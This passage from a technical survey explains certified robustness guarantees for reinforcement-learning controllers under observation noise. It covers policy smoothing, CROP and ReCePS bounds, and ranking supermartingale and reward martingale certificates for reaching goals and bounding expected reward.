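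Complex robot dynamics can be a greater obstacle to guaranteeing a reward than network size. Zhang and colleagues' Hopper policies have only two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and convex relaxation can bound how much an observation error changes their commands. But Zhang and colleagues did not derive a guaranteed reward from these bounds, because most of their simulated robots have dynamics too complex to bound the effect of a changed command.

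## Reward guarantees from noise added on purpose

Policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, can guarantee a reward without computing bounds on the network or the dynamics. The designer adds a random error w to every observation before the policy receives it, so the next state is

s' = f(s, π(s + δ + w)).

The adversary still chooses δ, within a total Euclidean budget of B for the episode. Each number in w is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the designer chooses. If σ is large compared with δ, the policy's inputs look much the same with and without an attack, so the attack cannot change the outcome by much.

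### One noisy observation

Suppose first that the outcome depends on a single noisy number, and that the policy succeeds with probability p when there is no attack. An attack of size B moves the centre of the noise from 0 to B. This does the most harm if the policy succeeds for every value below some threshold and fails above it. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The threshold is then σΦ⁻¹(p), and the probability of success under attack is

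Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.95, the threshold is 1.645σ. An attack of size B = σ leaves 0.645σ between the new centre and the threshold, so the probability of success falls to 0.74.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that no other set of successful values with the same p would lose more. The same formula holds for observations with many numbers, because only the noise in the direction of the attack matters. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used the formula in 2019 to certify image classifiers, which make a single decision per image.

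### An adversary that reacts to the noise

The errors and noise in all of an episode's observations can be joined into one long vector. If the adversary fixed all its errors in advance, this vector would have a normal distribution centred on those errors, and the classifier formula would apply.

However, an adversary can learn something about the noise from the policy's actions and use it to choose later perturbations. Suppose the adversary perturbs the second observation only when the first draw of noise was positive. The second input is then shifted in only half of all episodes, so the two inputs together no longer have a shifted normal distribution, and the classifier proof does not cover this case.

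Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by replacing the adversary with simpler ones that are at least as harmful in the worst case:

1. If the adversary chooses an error at random, some single choice does at least as much harm as the average. Replacing each random choice with the most harmful one makes the adversary deterministic.
2. If the adversary has budget left at the last step, enlarging its last error until it uses up the budget can only lower the worst-case probability of success.
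3. Once the history up to a step is given, the worst-case probability depends on the combined length of the remaining errors, but not on their direction or on how the adversary divides them between steps. One can therefore merge the last two errors into a single error of the same combined length at the earlier step. Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first number of the first observation.

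At the first observation, the adversary has no earlier noise to react to, so the formula applies again. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability at least p without an attack, it succeeds with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) against any adversary with budget B. "Success" can mean reaching a goal, staying safe or earning at least a given reward.

The proof compares worst cases over all possible systems. For a particular system, putting the entire perturbation into the first observation may be a poor attack, as it would be against a Pong player. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which the bound is exact. The policy wins if the first number it receives is below a threshold. A better guarantee therefore requires more knowledge of the system or the policy.

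The theorem allows the adversary to know the true state and all past noise, but not the current noise sample. An attacker who could predict the random number generator's output could cancel the noise, and the guarantee would fail.

### From probabilities to expected reward

The expected value of a nonnegative reward equals the area under the curve P(reward ≥ x) for x ≥ 0. The designer runs the smoothed policy many times without an attack to estimate this curve, uses the theorem to lower each point, and computes the area under the lowered curve.

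Suppose a policy earns 0, 50 or 100, and earns at least 50 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.8. Its expected reward is 50 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.8 = 89.5. For B = σ, the theorem guarantees only that the two probabilities are at least 0.908 and 0.437, so the guaranteed expected reward is about 67.

Because the probabilities come from a sample, the designer must first reduce them by a margin of error. A standard inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) that holds for the whole curve at once, where m is the number of episodes and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.014.

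### Long episodes

An error of size ε at each of T steps uses a total budget of ε√T. The table shows the guaranteed probability of success when the error at each step is a tenth of the added noise, ε = 0.1σ.

| Steps | Total budget | Guarantee for p = 0.95 | Guarantee for p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 100 | σ | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 1.73σ | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.16σ | 0.06 | 0.20 |

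The number of test episodes limits the guarantee, however good the policy is. Even if all 10,000 test episodes succeed, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997, and the guarantee falls below one half once B exceeds about 3.4σ.

Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem with the full game of Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 points. Their guarantee for the smoothed policy was lower than the score an undefended policy achieved under attack. They explain that the theorem must cover systems in which one error spoils all later rewards, whereas each round of Pong depends only loosely on the one before. σ would have to grow with the square root of the number of rounds to keep the same guarantee, but the policy does not tolerate more noise in a longer game.

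The cart shows the same gap between the guarantee and actual behaviour. A constant sensor error of −0.2 m keeps it from ever reaching its goal. If the designer adds normal noise with σ = 0.2 m to each reading, the cart arrives with probability 1 despite the error. But the constant error uses a budget of 4σ within 16 steps. Even if 99.9% of unattacked runs arrived within 16 steps, the theorem would guarantee only an 18% probability of arriving in that time under the error.

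### The first experiments

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each guarantee and 95% confidence:

- CartPole, with a maximum reward of 200
- Mountain Car, where the policy sets a car's acceleration and earns 1 if the car reaches its destination within 999 steps
- a single round of Pong, which usually lasts about 100 steps and earns 1 for a win
- 250 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road

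The policies were trained with the same kind of noise that was added later. In the Atari games, the simulator also repeated some actions at random. Without this randomness, a policy could have memorized a winning sequence of actions and ignored its observations, which would have made it immune to every attack.

For CartPole and one-round Pong, the guaranteed reward of the smoothed policy was higher than the measured reward of an undefended policy under attack. The attack reserved its perturbation budget for steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. In CartPole, the undefended policy that used the last five observations was much more vulnerable than one that used only the latest, probably because it had 20 inputs instead of four. With the single-observation policy, the guaranteed reward exceeded the undefended result only for large budgets.

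Attacks on the smoothed policies reduced reward far less than the theorem allows. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attacks were weak. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, later showed that such attacks can be weak. Against their own smoothed policies for three Atari games, a standard gradient attack removed 24% of the reward on average, while a version that included the smoothing noise in its calculations removed 62%. On Freeway, the standard attack lowered the score from 34 to 32, and the version that included the noise lowered it to 6.6.

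### A limit on every step

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing against an adversary that can introduce an error of up to ε at every step. It has three methods, one for actions and two for rewards.

The first averages each action's Q-value over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and picks the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no error smaller than

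(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the action. For q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.4, this radius is about 0.25σ. More noise increases the factor σ but also brings the averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. Freeway policies tolerated a σ of up to 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while most Pong policies needed a σ of 0.01 to 0.03.

The second method adds one draw of noise per step and bounds a percentile of the reward over H steps. The p-th percentile under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack, where p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ). For example, if ε√H = σ, the median under attack is at least the 16th percentile without one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover an adaptive adversary. But their bound matches the formula of Kumar and colleagues with B = ε√H, so the Kumar theorem extends it to adaptive adversaries.

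CROP also bounds the mean reward using a Lipschitz constant, but this bound is much looser than the one from Kumar and colleagues' theorem. For B = σ, it subtracts 80% of the range between the lowest and highest possible rewards, while theirs subtracts at most 38%.

For images, even the percentile bound covers only tiny errors. With 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, a bound on the median exists only for ε up to about 0.15σ. In Pong with σ = 0.03, this limit is a Euclidean error of 0.0046 per image, slightly more than changing one pixel by one of 255 brightness steps. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one step produces an error of 0.33.

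The third method builds a search tree like the one for the simulated car in the previous section, using the radii from the first method to find the possible actions. The lowest total reward in the tree is the bound. The method covers adaptive adversaries, but it requires a deterministic system and a fixed starting state, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues applied it to 200 steps. For some Freeway policies, the bound equalled the reward under an actual attack, so it could not have been higher. For Pong, it was above zero only for small errors.

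Each of its radii comes from a sample and holds with 95% confidence, so the radii for N attackable states all hold together with a confidence of only 0.95^N, which is below one half for N = 14. A stricter confidence level for each state would solve this and widen the margin of error only slightly.

Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods. Policies that did equally well under attack sometimes had very different guarantees. On Pong, Zhang and colleagues' regularizer with convex relaxation gave the best guarantees, while another method that trains on computed worst-case bounds did best on Freeway.

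### Other kinds of budget

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) replaces the curve of probabilities with an optimization problem. Its method, ReCePS, finds the lowest expected reward among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. The distance is large enough to include every distribution that an attack within the budget could produce. There are infinitely many such distributions, but the problem has an equivalent form with only two unknowns. ReCePS estimates these from 1,000 episodes and then computes the bound from 10,000 new ones, with 99% confidence.

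Changing the measure of distance adapts the method to a different limit on the adversary's budget. One version limits the total size of all changes (the 1-norm), and another limits the number of actions the adversary may replace. In the second version, the designer makes the policy choose a different action with a fixed probability at each step, which serves the same purpose as observation noise. In CartPole, Mu and colleagues tested probabilities of 0.16 and 0.3 against up to ten replaced actions.

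The 1-norm version adds little when the noise is normally distributed. The 2-norm of an error is never larger than its 1-norm, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues already covers a 1-norm budget of the same size, and its bound can be better. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, the theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 0.74, while the distance that ReCePS uses for the 1-norm guarantees only 0.57.

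For 2-norm budgets, Mu and colleagues report higher guarantees than Kumar and colleagues, especially on Freeway. The advantage is smaller when σ is larger. They attribute the improvement to information that the older method loses by dividing the reward into thresholds. With unlimited episodes and thresholds, however, no method that uses only the unattacked rewards can improve on the older bound, because there is always a one-step game that has the same rewards without an attack and exactly the guaranteed reward under the worst attack. Any valid gain must therefore come from handling a limited sample better.

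### Risk-averse objectives

Expected reward ignores variation between episodes. To take this variation into account, Li and colleagues extended ReCePS to the exponential utility

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the reward and β is negative. For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalizes variation more strongly. For example, a policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5, but for β = −0.2 its utility is only 2.8.

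To compute the bound, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, which, taken literally, would exclude most attacks. The assumption is unnecessary for 1-norm and 2-norm budgets, because Kumar and colleagues prove that concentrating the budget on the first observation covers the worst case for every reward threshold, and U depends only on the probabilities of exceeding those thresholds.

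Li and colleagues present their framework for all p-norms with finite p, but its assumption can fail when p is greater than 2. Under a fixed 4-norm budget, an error spread evenly over 100 steps can have about three times the Euclidean size of an error confined to one step. The paper's experiments use only the 1-norm and the 2-norm.

To test whether risk-averse training improves the guarantee, Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β, then computed each policy's guarantee at several other values, including the one that corresponds to ordinary expected reward. The tasks were CartPole (σ = 0.2), landing a simulated spacecraft (σ = 0.05) and deciding when to service a machine (σ = 0.5). Risk-averse training generally gave higher guarantees than ordinary training. In the spacecraft task, the guarantee for expected reward rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then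 fell at −0.8. The other two tasks also showed a rise followed by a fall.

The machine task suggests why. The machine's wear ranges from 0 to 10, servicing it costs 2, and waiting until wear reaches 9 costs 5. The best policy services the machine once wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers this threshold, so a false reading is less likely to change the decision. If the threshold is too low, unnecessary servicing raises the total cost.

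The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which Li and colleagues normalized, so −0.7 is not a general recommendation. The spacecraft tests used budgets of up to 1, or 20σ. At that size, no valid guarantee based on sampled rewards can be much above the lowest possible reward, so only the results for much smaller budgets are informative.

### The price of the noise

The noise also makes the policy perform worse without an attack. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed policies earned much less reward than unsmoothed ones when there was no attack, and were hardly more robust when there was. For policies that choose from a list of actions, they add a second network trained to remove the noise before the observation reaches the policy. For policies that output continuous commands, they train the policy with smoothing from the start. Under the strongest attack, their policies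 earned on average 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed ones. But in the Atari game RoadRunner, the new policy's score still fell from about 47,000 to zero under errors of up to 0.05 per pixel.

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained the policy to increase the radius within which its action cannot change. This raised the guaranteed reward to as much as twice that of policies trained only on noisy observations. They note that guaranteed rewards are usually far below what the same policy earns without noise, and drop quickly to zero as the budget grows.

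The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, so a designer who switches the noise off after certification to recover the lost performance also loses the guarantee. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.1 reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy compared. The paper therefore recommends using the policy without smoothing, which the guarantee does not cover, and treats the certificate only as a check that the policy does not react too abruptly.

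The guarantee also depends on the test episodes. A 95% confidence level means the procedure gives a false bound in at most 5% of cases, which is separate from the probability of success in any one episode. If the tests run in a simulator, p describes the simulator, and a real machine with different dynamics may have a lower p. The sensor's own noise can replace the added noise only if it consists of independent normal draws of known size, which few real sensors provide.

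## Proving that a controller under random noise reaches its goal

Smoothing guarantees weaken in long episodes because the adversary can accumulate small errors. If all errors are random and independent, a proof can cover unlimited time. The proof requires a function of the state that falls on average at every step until the system reaches its goal.

### Three claims about the termination time

Random errors make the termination time T random as well. One can then make three claims about it, each stronger than the one before:

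- almost-sure termination, P(T < ∞) = 1
- finite expected termination time, E[T] < ∞
- exponentially falling tails, P(T > n) ≤ a·e^(−bn) for some positive constants a and b and all large n

The expected time is the sum of P(T > n) over all n ≥ 0, so exponentially falling tails make it finite. A finite expected time implies that T is finite with probability 1. Computer scientists call having a finite expected time "positive" almost-sure termination. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) cites a random walk that Pólya studied in 1921 to show that T can be finite with probability 1 and still have an infinite expected value.

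In this walk, a counter starts at 1, goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops at 0. Let q be the probability that it ever stops. From 2, the counter must first fall to 1 and then to 0, and each of these has probability q, so

q = 1/2 + q²/2.

The only solution is q = 1, so the walk stops with probability 1. Let h be the expected time to stop from 1. The expected time from 2 is 2h, so h = 1 + (1/2)·2h = 1 + h. No finite h satisfies this equation, so the expected time is infinite. About 8% of walks are still running after 100 steps, and about 0.8% after 10,000.

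A slight bias towards the goal changes this. If the counter goes down with probability 0.6, then h = 1 + 0.4·2h, so the expected time is 5 steps. *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) states that, in general, walks of this kind have a finite expected time if they are biased towards the goal and may never arrive if they are biased away from it.

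### Ranking supermartingales

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. A gambler's money in a casino is one example. The counter in the unbiased walk is also a supermartingale, because its expected next value equals its present one. Being a supermartingale is therefore not enough to prove that the expected time to reach the goal is finite.

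A ranking supermartingale must also fall by a fixed amount. For a controller with observation errors, it is a function V of the true state that satisfies two conditions for some ε > 0 (here ε is the size of the fall, not an error budget):

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- E[V(f(s, π(s + δ)))] ≤ V(s) − ε in every state outside the goal set

The second condition averages over the random error δ. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, prove in a few lines that such a function bounds the expected time. Suppose V stops changing once the system arrives. At step k, its expected value then falls by at least ε times the probability that the system is still running, P(T > k). After n steps,

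0 ≤ E[V(sₙ)] ≤ V(s₀) − ε·[P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)].

The sum in brackets can therefore never exceed V(s₀)/ε. As n grows, it approaches the expected termination time, so

E[T] ≤ V(s₀)/ε.

In other words, the system starts with a supply V(s₀), uses up at least ε per step on average, and cannot go below zero.

Markov's inequality then gives P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(s₀)/(εt). Lechner and colleagues also derive a bound that falls exponentially in t, using Azuma's inequality for supermartingales whose change per step is bounded. They state this condition as a limit on how far the state moves in one step, but their proof requires a limit on how much V changes.

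If V has a maximum M, a simpler argument also gives exponential tails. By Markov's inequality, the system arrives within 2M/ε steps with probability at least 1/2, wherever it starts. If it has not arrived by then, the same bound applies from its new position, so the probability that it has not arrived at least halves with every further 2M/ε steps.

Conversely, every system with a finite expected time has a ranking supermartingale: the expected remaining time V(s) from state s, which each step reduces by exactly 1 on average. Such a function is hard to find without already knowing the expected time. In *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks*, Winkler and Kovács (2025) give a short program that adds either −n + 3 or n + 5 to a number in round n, with equal probability, and stops when the number becomes negative. The number rises by 4 per round on average, yet the expected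 time is finite because the random steps keep growing. They prove this by another method and know of no explicit ranking supermartingale for the program.

The unbiased walk cannot have a ranking supermartingale, because its expected time to reach the goal is infinite. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) provides a weaker certificate for such cases that proves arrival with probability 1 but does not bound the expected time.

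### A certificate for the cart

With independent errors drawn uniformly from between −0.2 and 0.2 m, the cart's next position is uniform between 0.5s − 0.1 and 0.5s + 0.1. A natural candidate for V is its distance from the mark. If |s| is at least 0.2, the expected next distance is 0.5|s|, so the distance falls by at least 0.1. Closer in, some errors carry the cart past the mark. For |s| between 0.1 and 0.2, the expected next distance is 1.25s² + 0.05, and the expected fall is

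|s| − 1.25s² − 0.05.

The expected decrease in |s| per step is smallest at the edge of the goal set, where it is 0.1 − 0.0125 − 0.05 = 0.0375. The function V(s) = |s|/0.0375 therefore falls by at least 1 per step in expectation everywhere outside the goal set. From s = 1, the expected time to reach the goal set is at most 1/0.0375, or about 26.7 steps.

This bound is correct but loose, because the certificate counts only 0.0375 m of progress per step, although the first step covers 0.5 m on average. The earlier direct calculation gave 7 steps, and the true expected time is about 4 steps.

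A better function gives a tighter bound. Let V be 0 in the goal set and 0.875 + 5|s| outside it. When |s| is between 0.1 and 0.4, the next position is outside the goal set with probability 2.5|s|, and in that case its average distance from 0 is 0.1 + 0.25|s|. The expected decrease in V per step is therefore exactly 1 at |s| = 0.1 and |s| = 0.4, and slightly more in between. When |s| is above 0.4, the expected decrease is 2.5|s|, which is also at least 1. The expected time to reach the goal set from s = 1 is therefore at most 5.875 steps, which is below the direct bound.

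The first certificate also bounds the probability of a long run. Within 1 m of the mark, V is at most 26.7, so the probability of still running at least halves every 54 steps and is below four in a million after 1,000 steps. Azuma's inequality gives a much weaker bound of about 19%, because V can change by as much as 16 in one step.

The condition fails against an adversary. At s = 0.2, an error of −0.2 leaves the cart where it is, so neither this V nor any other function of s can decrease.

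The certificate proves only that the cart reaches the target set. If the cart did not stop there, it could leave again, because an error of −0.2 takes it from 0.1 to 0.15 m. Lechner and colleagues prove stability, a stronger property that also requires that the system never leave the target set once inside.

### From programs to neural controllers

In 1967, Floyd proved that ordinary programs stop by using ranking functions, which must fall at every step and cannot fall forever. In 2013, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan extended the idea to programs that make random choices by requiring the function to fall only in expectation. Later tools for programs mostly searched for linear or polynomial functions. Lechner and colleagues applied the method to neural-network controllers and used a second neural network as the function V.

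Control theory already had a similar tool, the stochastic Lyapunov function. It must also decrease in expectation, though not by a fixed amount, and it must be exactly zero in the target set, which is very hard to achieve with a neural network. A ranking supermartingale can take any non-negative value there. If a network V has a negative minimum −m on a bounded set of states, adding m everywhere makes it non-negative without changing its expected decrease, but this raises the bound on the expected time to reach the target to (V(s₀) + m)/ε.

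The search for V alternates between training and checking. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, describe the loop as follows, here simplified to the case of reaching a goal:

1. The program places a grid of points over the set of states.
2. For each grid point outside the goal set, it draws several random errors and simulates the next states.
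3. It trains V to be lower at these next states, on average, than at the point itself, with a penalty for a large Lipschitz constant.
4. It checks every grid point, using a proven bound on the expected value instead of a sample average.
5. If some points fail, it adds new samples there and trains V again.

The loop ends when every point passes or time runs out. If time runs out, the controller may still be reliable, since training may simply have failed to find a certificate. The loop can also adjust the policy, so a designer can use it to repair a controller that fails the check.

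### Slack for the gaps in the grid

The conditions must hold in every state, including those between grid points. Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and let L_V, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V by at most L_V·τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π·τ, and therefore the value of V at the next state by at most L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. Observation errors make no difference here, because the same δ shifts both inputs to the policy. If the expected fall at every grid point exceeds τK, with

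K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1),

then V also falls in every state in between.

For the cart's first certificate, L_V is about 26.7, L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, which gives K ≈ 66.7. The fall at the edge of the goal set is 1, so τ must be below 0.015 m. Just over 60 grid points are enough to cover the 1.8 m of track outside the goal set. The formula overestimates K because it adds the effects of the position and the command, which partly cancel. With the exact effect on the next position, K would be 40, and about 36 points would be enough.

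The tighter certificate for the cart is harder to check this way because it jumps from 0 to 1.375 at the edge of the goal set. A network could only approximate the jump with a very steep slope, which would increase L_V and require a much finer grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, reduce the computation needed. They compute tighter Lipschitz constants, use interval bounds for the lowest value of V around each grid point, and refine the grid only where a point fails and a finer grid could help. They developed these methods for certificates that also cover unsafe states.

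### Cells for the noise

The average of V over the next states has no known formula when V is a neural network. Sampling can estimate it, but a proof requires an upper bound. The program therefore divides the range of the noise into cells. For each cell, it uses the interval propagation described earlier to compute an upper bound on V at the next state, then multiplies that bound by the cell's probability. The sum of these products is at least as large as the true average.

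For observation errors, the program must pass each cell through the policy, the dynamics and then V. The table shows the result for the cart at the edge of the goal set (s = 0.1), with equal cells and exact bounds in each.

| Cells | Bound on expected next distance (m) | Proven fall in V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | none; V may rise by 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0875 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.065 | 0.93 |
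| Exact average | 0.0625 | 1 |

With a single cell, the bound assumes the worst error every time, as if an adversary chose it. More cells bring the bound closer to the true average. With fewer cells, the proven decrease is smaller but must still exceed τK, so four cells require grid points about three times as dense as 40 cells do.

Lechner and colleagues tested the full method on two simulated systems with two state variables each, a linear system with a limited command and an inverted pendulum. Both had bounded random noise in the dynamics and no errors in the observations. The policies had two layers of 128 neurons, and V had one such layer. After four rounds of training and checking, which took 559 seconds, the method proved that the linear system settles into its target region. The proof for the pendulum took two rounds and 176 seconds.

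The linear system needed τ = 0.002, which on a square grid requires about 100,000 points outside the target region. With four state variables, the same spacing rule would require about 40 billion points, so the method scales as poorly as the earlier grid calculations.

Zhi and colleagues, whose reward bounds require a finitely terminating system, suggest checking this requirement with the method of Lechner and colleagues.

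### What the assumptions do

The state space must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, so that a finite grid can cover it and V has a lowest and a highest value. The system must also stay inside this set, as the cart does when its errors are at most 0.2 m. With normally distributed errors, the method would apply only if something else kept the cart inside the set, such as buffers at both ends of the track.

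**Lipschitz functions.** The slack τK depends on Lipschitz constants for the policy and the dynamics. Common neural networks with continuous outputs have such a constant, but a policy that picks from a list of actions does not, because its command jumps where the selected action changes. Dynamics with sudden impacts can also lack one.

**Independence over time.** The condition on V assumes that the sensor draws a new error at every step, independently of earlier ones. If the sensor instead draws one error and keeps it, the cart may never reach its goal. The cart's certificate still passes the check, because the check uses only the distribution of a single error. The proof fails because the first move reveals the error, and given that error, the expected value of V may not decrease at the next step.

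The noise must have bounded support or independent coordinates so that the program can cut it into finitely many cells with known probabilities. If the support is bounded, the program can divide a box around it directly. If the support is unbounded but the coordinates are independent, the program can divide each coordinate into slices of equal probability. For a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and ten slices, the top slice runs from 0.256 m to infinity. V still has a finite maximum there because the state space is bounded. Because the coordinates are independent, the probability of a cell is the product of the probabilities of its slices.

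### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces functions of the state, namely estimates of future reward. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that such a function can itself serve as a certificate if the designer chooses the right reward. In the simplest case, the system earns 1 for every step in the goal set and 0 elsewhere, and it stays in the goal set after arriving. If V^π is the policy's expected discounted reward, the certificate is

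W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s).

This equals the expected discounted number of steps before arrival. For the cart with an exact sensor and γ = 0.9, W(1) is about 3.44, the discounted sum from the first section without its minus sign. After one step, W falls to 2.71. As γ approaches 1, W approaches the expected termination time, which is the ideal ranking supermartingale.

The theorem assumes that the policy reaches its goal with probability 1 and that the expected time to reach it from any state is at most H. W then falls by at least γ^(H−1) per step. For the noisy cart, with H = 7 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.94. For a system with H = 100 and γ = 0.9, the guaranteed fall is only 0.00003, which a small error in a learned value function could hide. A designer who does not know whether the assumptions hold can still compute W and check directly whether it falls. This check is necessary even though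 the theorem removes the need to search for a certificate.

Abate and colleagues prove their results for both continuous and finite systems, and for more complex tasks, such as visiting two zones again and again while avoiding holes. They ran experiments in a simulated 20 × 20 maze, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that succeeds with probability 1 with one that does not, and computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. All the certificates for the successful policies passed the check and all the others failed. PRISM, an established tool for finite probabilistic systems, confirmed these results. The experiments did not include neural networks or continuous states.

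### Uncertain parameters

A certificate normally requires knowing the noise distribution and the dynamics exactly. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, allow both to depend on unknown constants within given ranges. They treat these constants as extra state variables that never change, and require the certificate to be valid for every allowed value.

The same approach can handle a persistent sensor error. Suppose the cart's sensor has a constant bias u of at most 0.05 m as well as the independent uniform error. The state becomes (s, u). At the edge of the goal set, the worst bias reduces the expected fall in distance from 0.0375 m to about 0.0219 m. The function |s|/0.0219 is therefore a certificate for every such bias, and the expected time from s = 1 is at most about 46 steps. Distance works as a certificate for any limit on the bias below 0.1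 m. At 0.1 m, the expected fall at the edge of the goal set is zero, so a different function is needed.

Mallik and Žikelić search for polynomial certificates and policies with automatic equation solvers. Their test system is a random walk in one dimension that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with a probability of at least 0.9. At each step, its position changes by

a + u₁ + u₂·r,

where a is an action between 0 and 0.6, r is uniform between −0.75 and 0.25, and u₁ and u₂ are the unknown constants. The program splits the range of the constants into boxes. For each box, it tries to prove either that some policy meets the target or that every policy misses 90 with a probability of at least 0.1. If it can prove neither, it cuts the box in half.

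In each of three variants of this system, the faster of two solvers classified at least 85% of the range in under two and a half minutes. In one variant, both solvers exceeded the 15-minute limit when required to classify 87.5%. The experiments did not include neural-network controllers. Each added constant makes the search harder in the same way as an added state variable.

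## Bounding the expected reward and its tails under random noise

A termination certificate gives an upper bound on the average time a controller takes to reach its goal. If every step earns −1, the total reward is minus the termination time, so the certificate also gives a lower bound on the expected reward. In most tasks the reward varies from step to step, and for these Zhi and colleagues use reward martingales, a pair of functions that bound the expected total reward from above and below.

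The method comes from program analysis. *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs* (2019) uses polynomials to bound the expected cost of running a program that makes random choices. Zhi and colleagues adapt this to controllers with noisy observations and replace the polynomials with neural networks.

### Upper and lower reward martingales

Let h be a function of the true state. Outside the goal set, its pre-expectation is the reward for the present step plus the average value of h after that step:

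pre_h(s) = r + E[h(f(s, π(s + δ)))].

Inside the goal set, where the system has stopped, pre_h(s) = h(s). An upper reward martingale satisfies two conditions:

- K ≤ h(s) ≤ K′ in every state of the goal set
- pre_h(s) ≤ h(s) in every other state

A lower reward martingale satisfies the same conditions with pre_h(s) ≥ h(s) in the second line. If the system is finitely terminating and h changes by a limited amount per step, the total reward R from the starting state s₀ satisfies

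- E[R] ≤ h(s₀) − K for an upper reward martingale
- E[R] ≥ h(s₀) − K′ for a lower one.

The ideal h is the expected reward still to come. It meets the second condition with equality and is zero in the goal set, which makes both bounds exact. The constants K and K′ allow for a neural network that is not exactly zero in the goal set. Zhi and colleagues set them to −0.01 and 0.01.

In one example from the 2019 work on programs, a polynomial gives the exact expected total cost. A counter x goes down by 1 with probability 3/4 and up by 1 with probability 1/4, until it falls below 1. After each move, the new value of x is added to the total cost with probability 2/3 and subtracted from it with probability 1/3. The function (x² + x)/3 meets the conditions for both the upper and lower bounds, so it equals the expected total cost, which is about 3,367 when x starts at 100.

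For the cart with independent uniform errors, suppose each step earns −1. The first termination certificate, V(s) = |s|/0.0375, falls by at least 1 per step on average. The function h = −V therefore rises by at least 1, which makes up for the reward of −1, so h is a lower reward martingale. Its highest value in the goal set is K′ = 0, and the bound from s = 1 is

E[R] ≥ h(1) − K′ = −26.7.

The tighter certificate from the previous section improves the lower bound to −5.875. An upper reward martingale needs a function that rises by at most 1 per step on average. One such function is 0 in the goal set and −(1.15 + 2|s|) outside it, for starting points within 1 m of the mark. It gives E[R] ≤ −3.15, so the expected reward lies between −5.875 and −3.15, and its true value is about −4.

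### Why the bounds hold

The proof uses Yₙ, the reward collected in the first n steps plus h(sₙ), so Y₀ = h(s₀). For an upper reward martingale, the expected change in the next step, pre_h(s) − h(s), is never positive, so Y is a supermartingale and E[Yₙ] ≤ h(s₀) for every fixed n. When the system arrives at time T, Y_T = R + h(s_T), which is at least R + K. If E[Y_T] ≤ h(s₀) also holds, then E[R] ≤ h(s₀) − K, which is the upper bound. For a lower reward martingale, all the inequalities are reversed.

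However, T is random, and an inequality that holds at every fixed step may fail at a random one. The optional stopping theorem gives conditions under which it still holds. Zhi and colleagues use the version that requires the expected termination time to be finite and Y to change by at most a constant C at each step.

To see where the finite expected time enters, stop the process either at step n or on arrival, whichever comes first. The expected value of Y is still at most h(s₀). If the system is still running at step n, Y can change by at most C in each remaining step, so waiting until arrival changes its expected value by at most

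C·[P(T > n) + P(T > n + 1) + …].

The same sum started from zero equals E[T]. If E[T] is finite, the part from n onwards shrinks to zero as n grows, so the inequality holds at T. If E[T] is infinite, the sum from any n onwards is also infinite, and the argument doesn't establish the inequality.

### Two systems where the bounds fail

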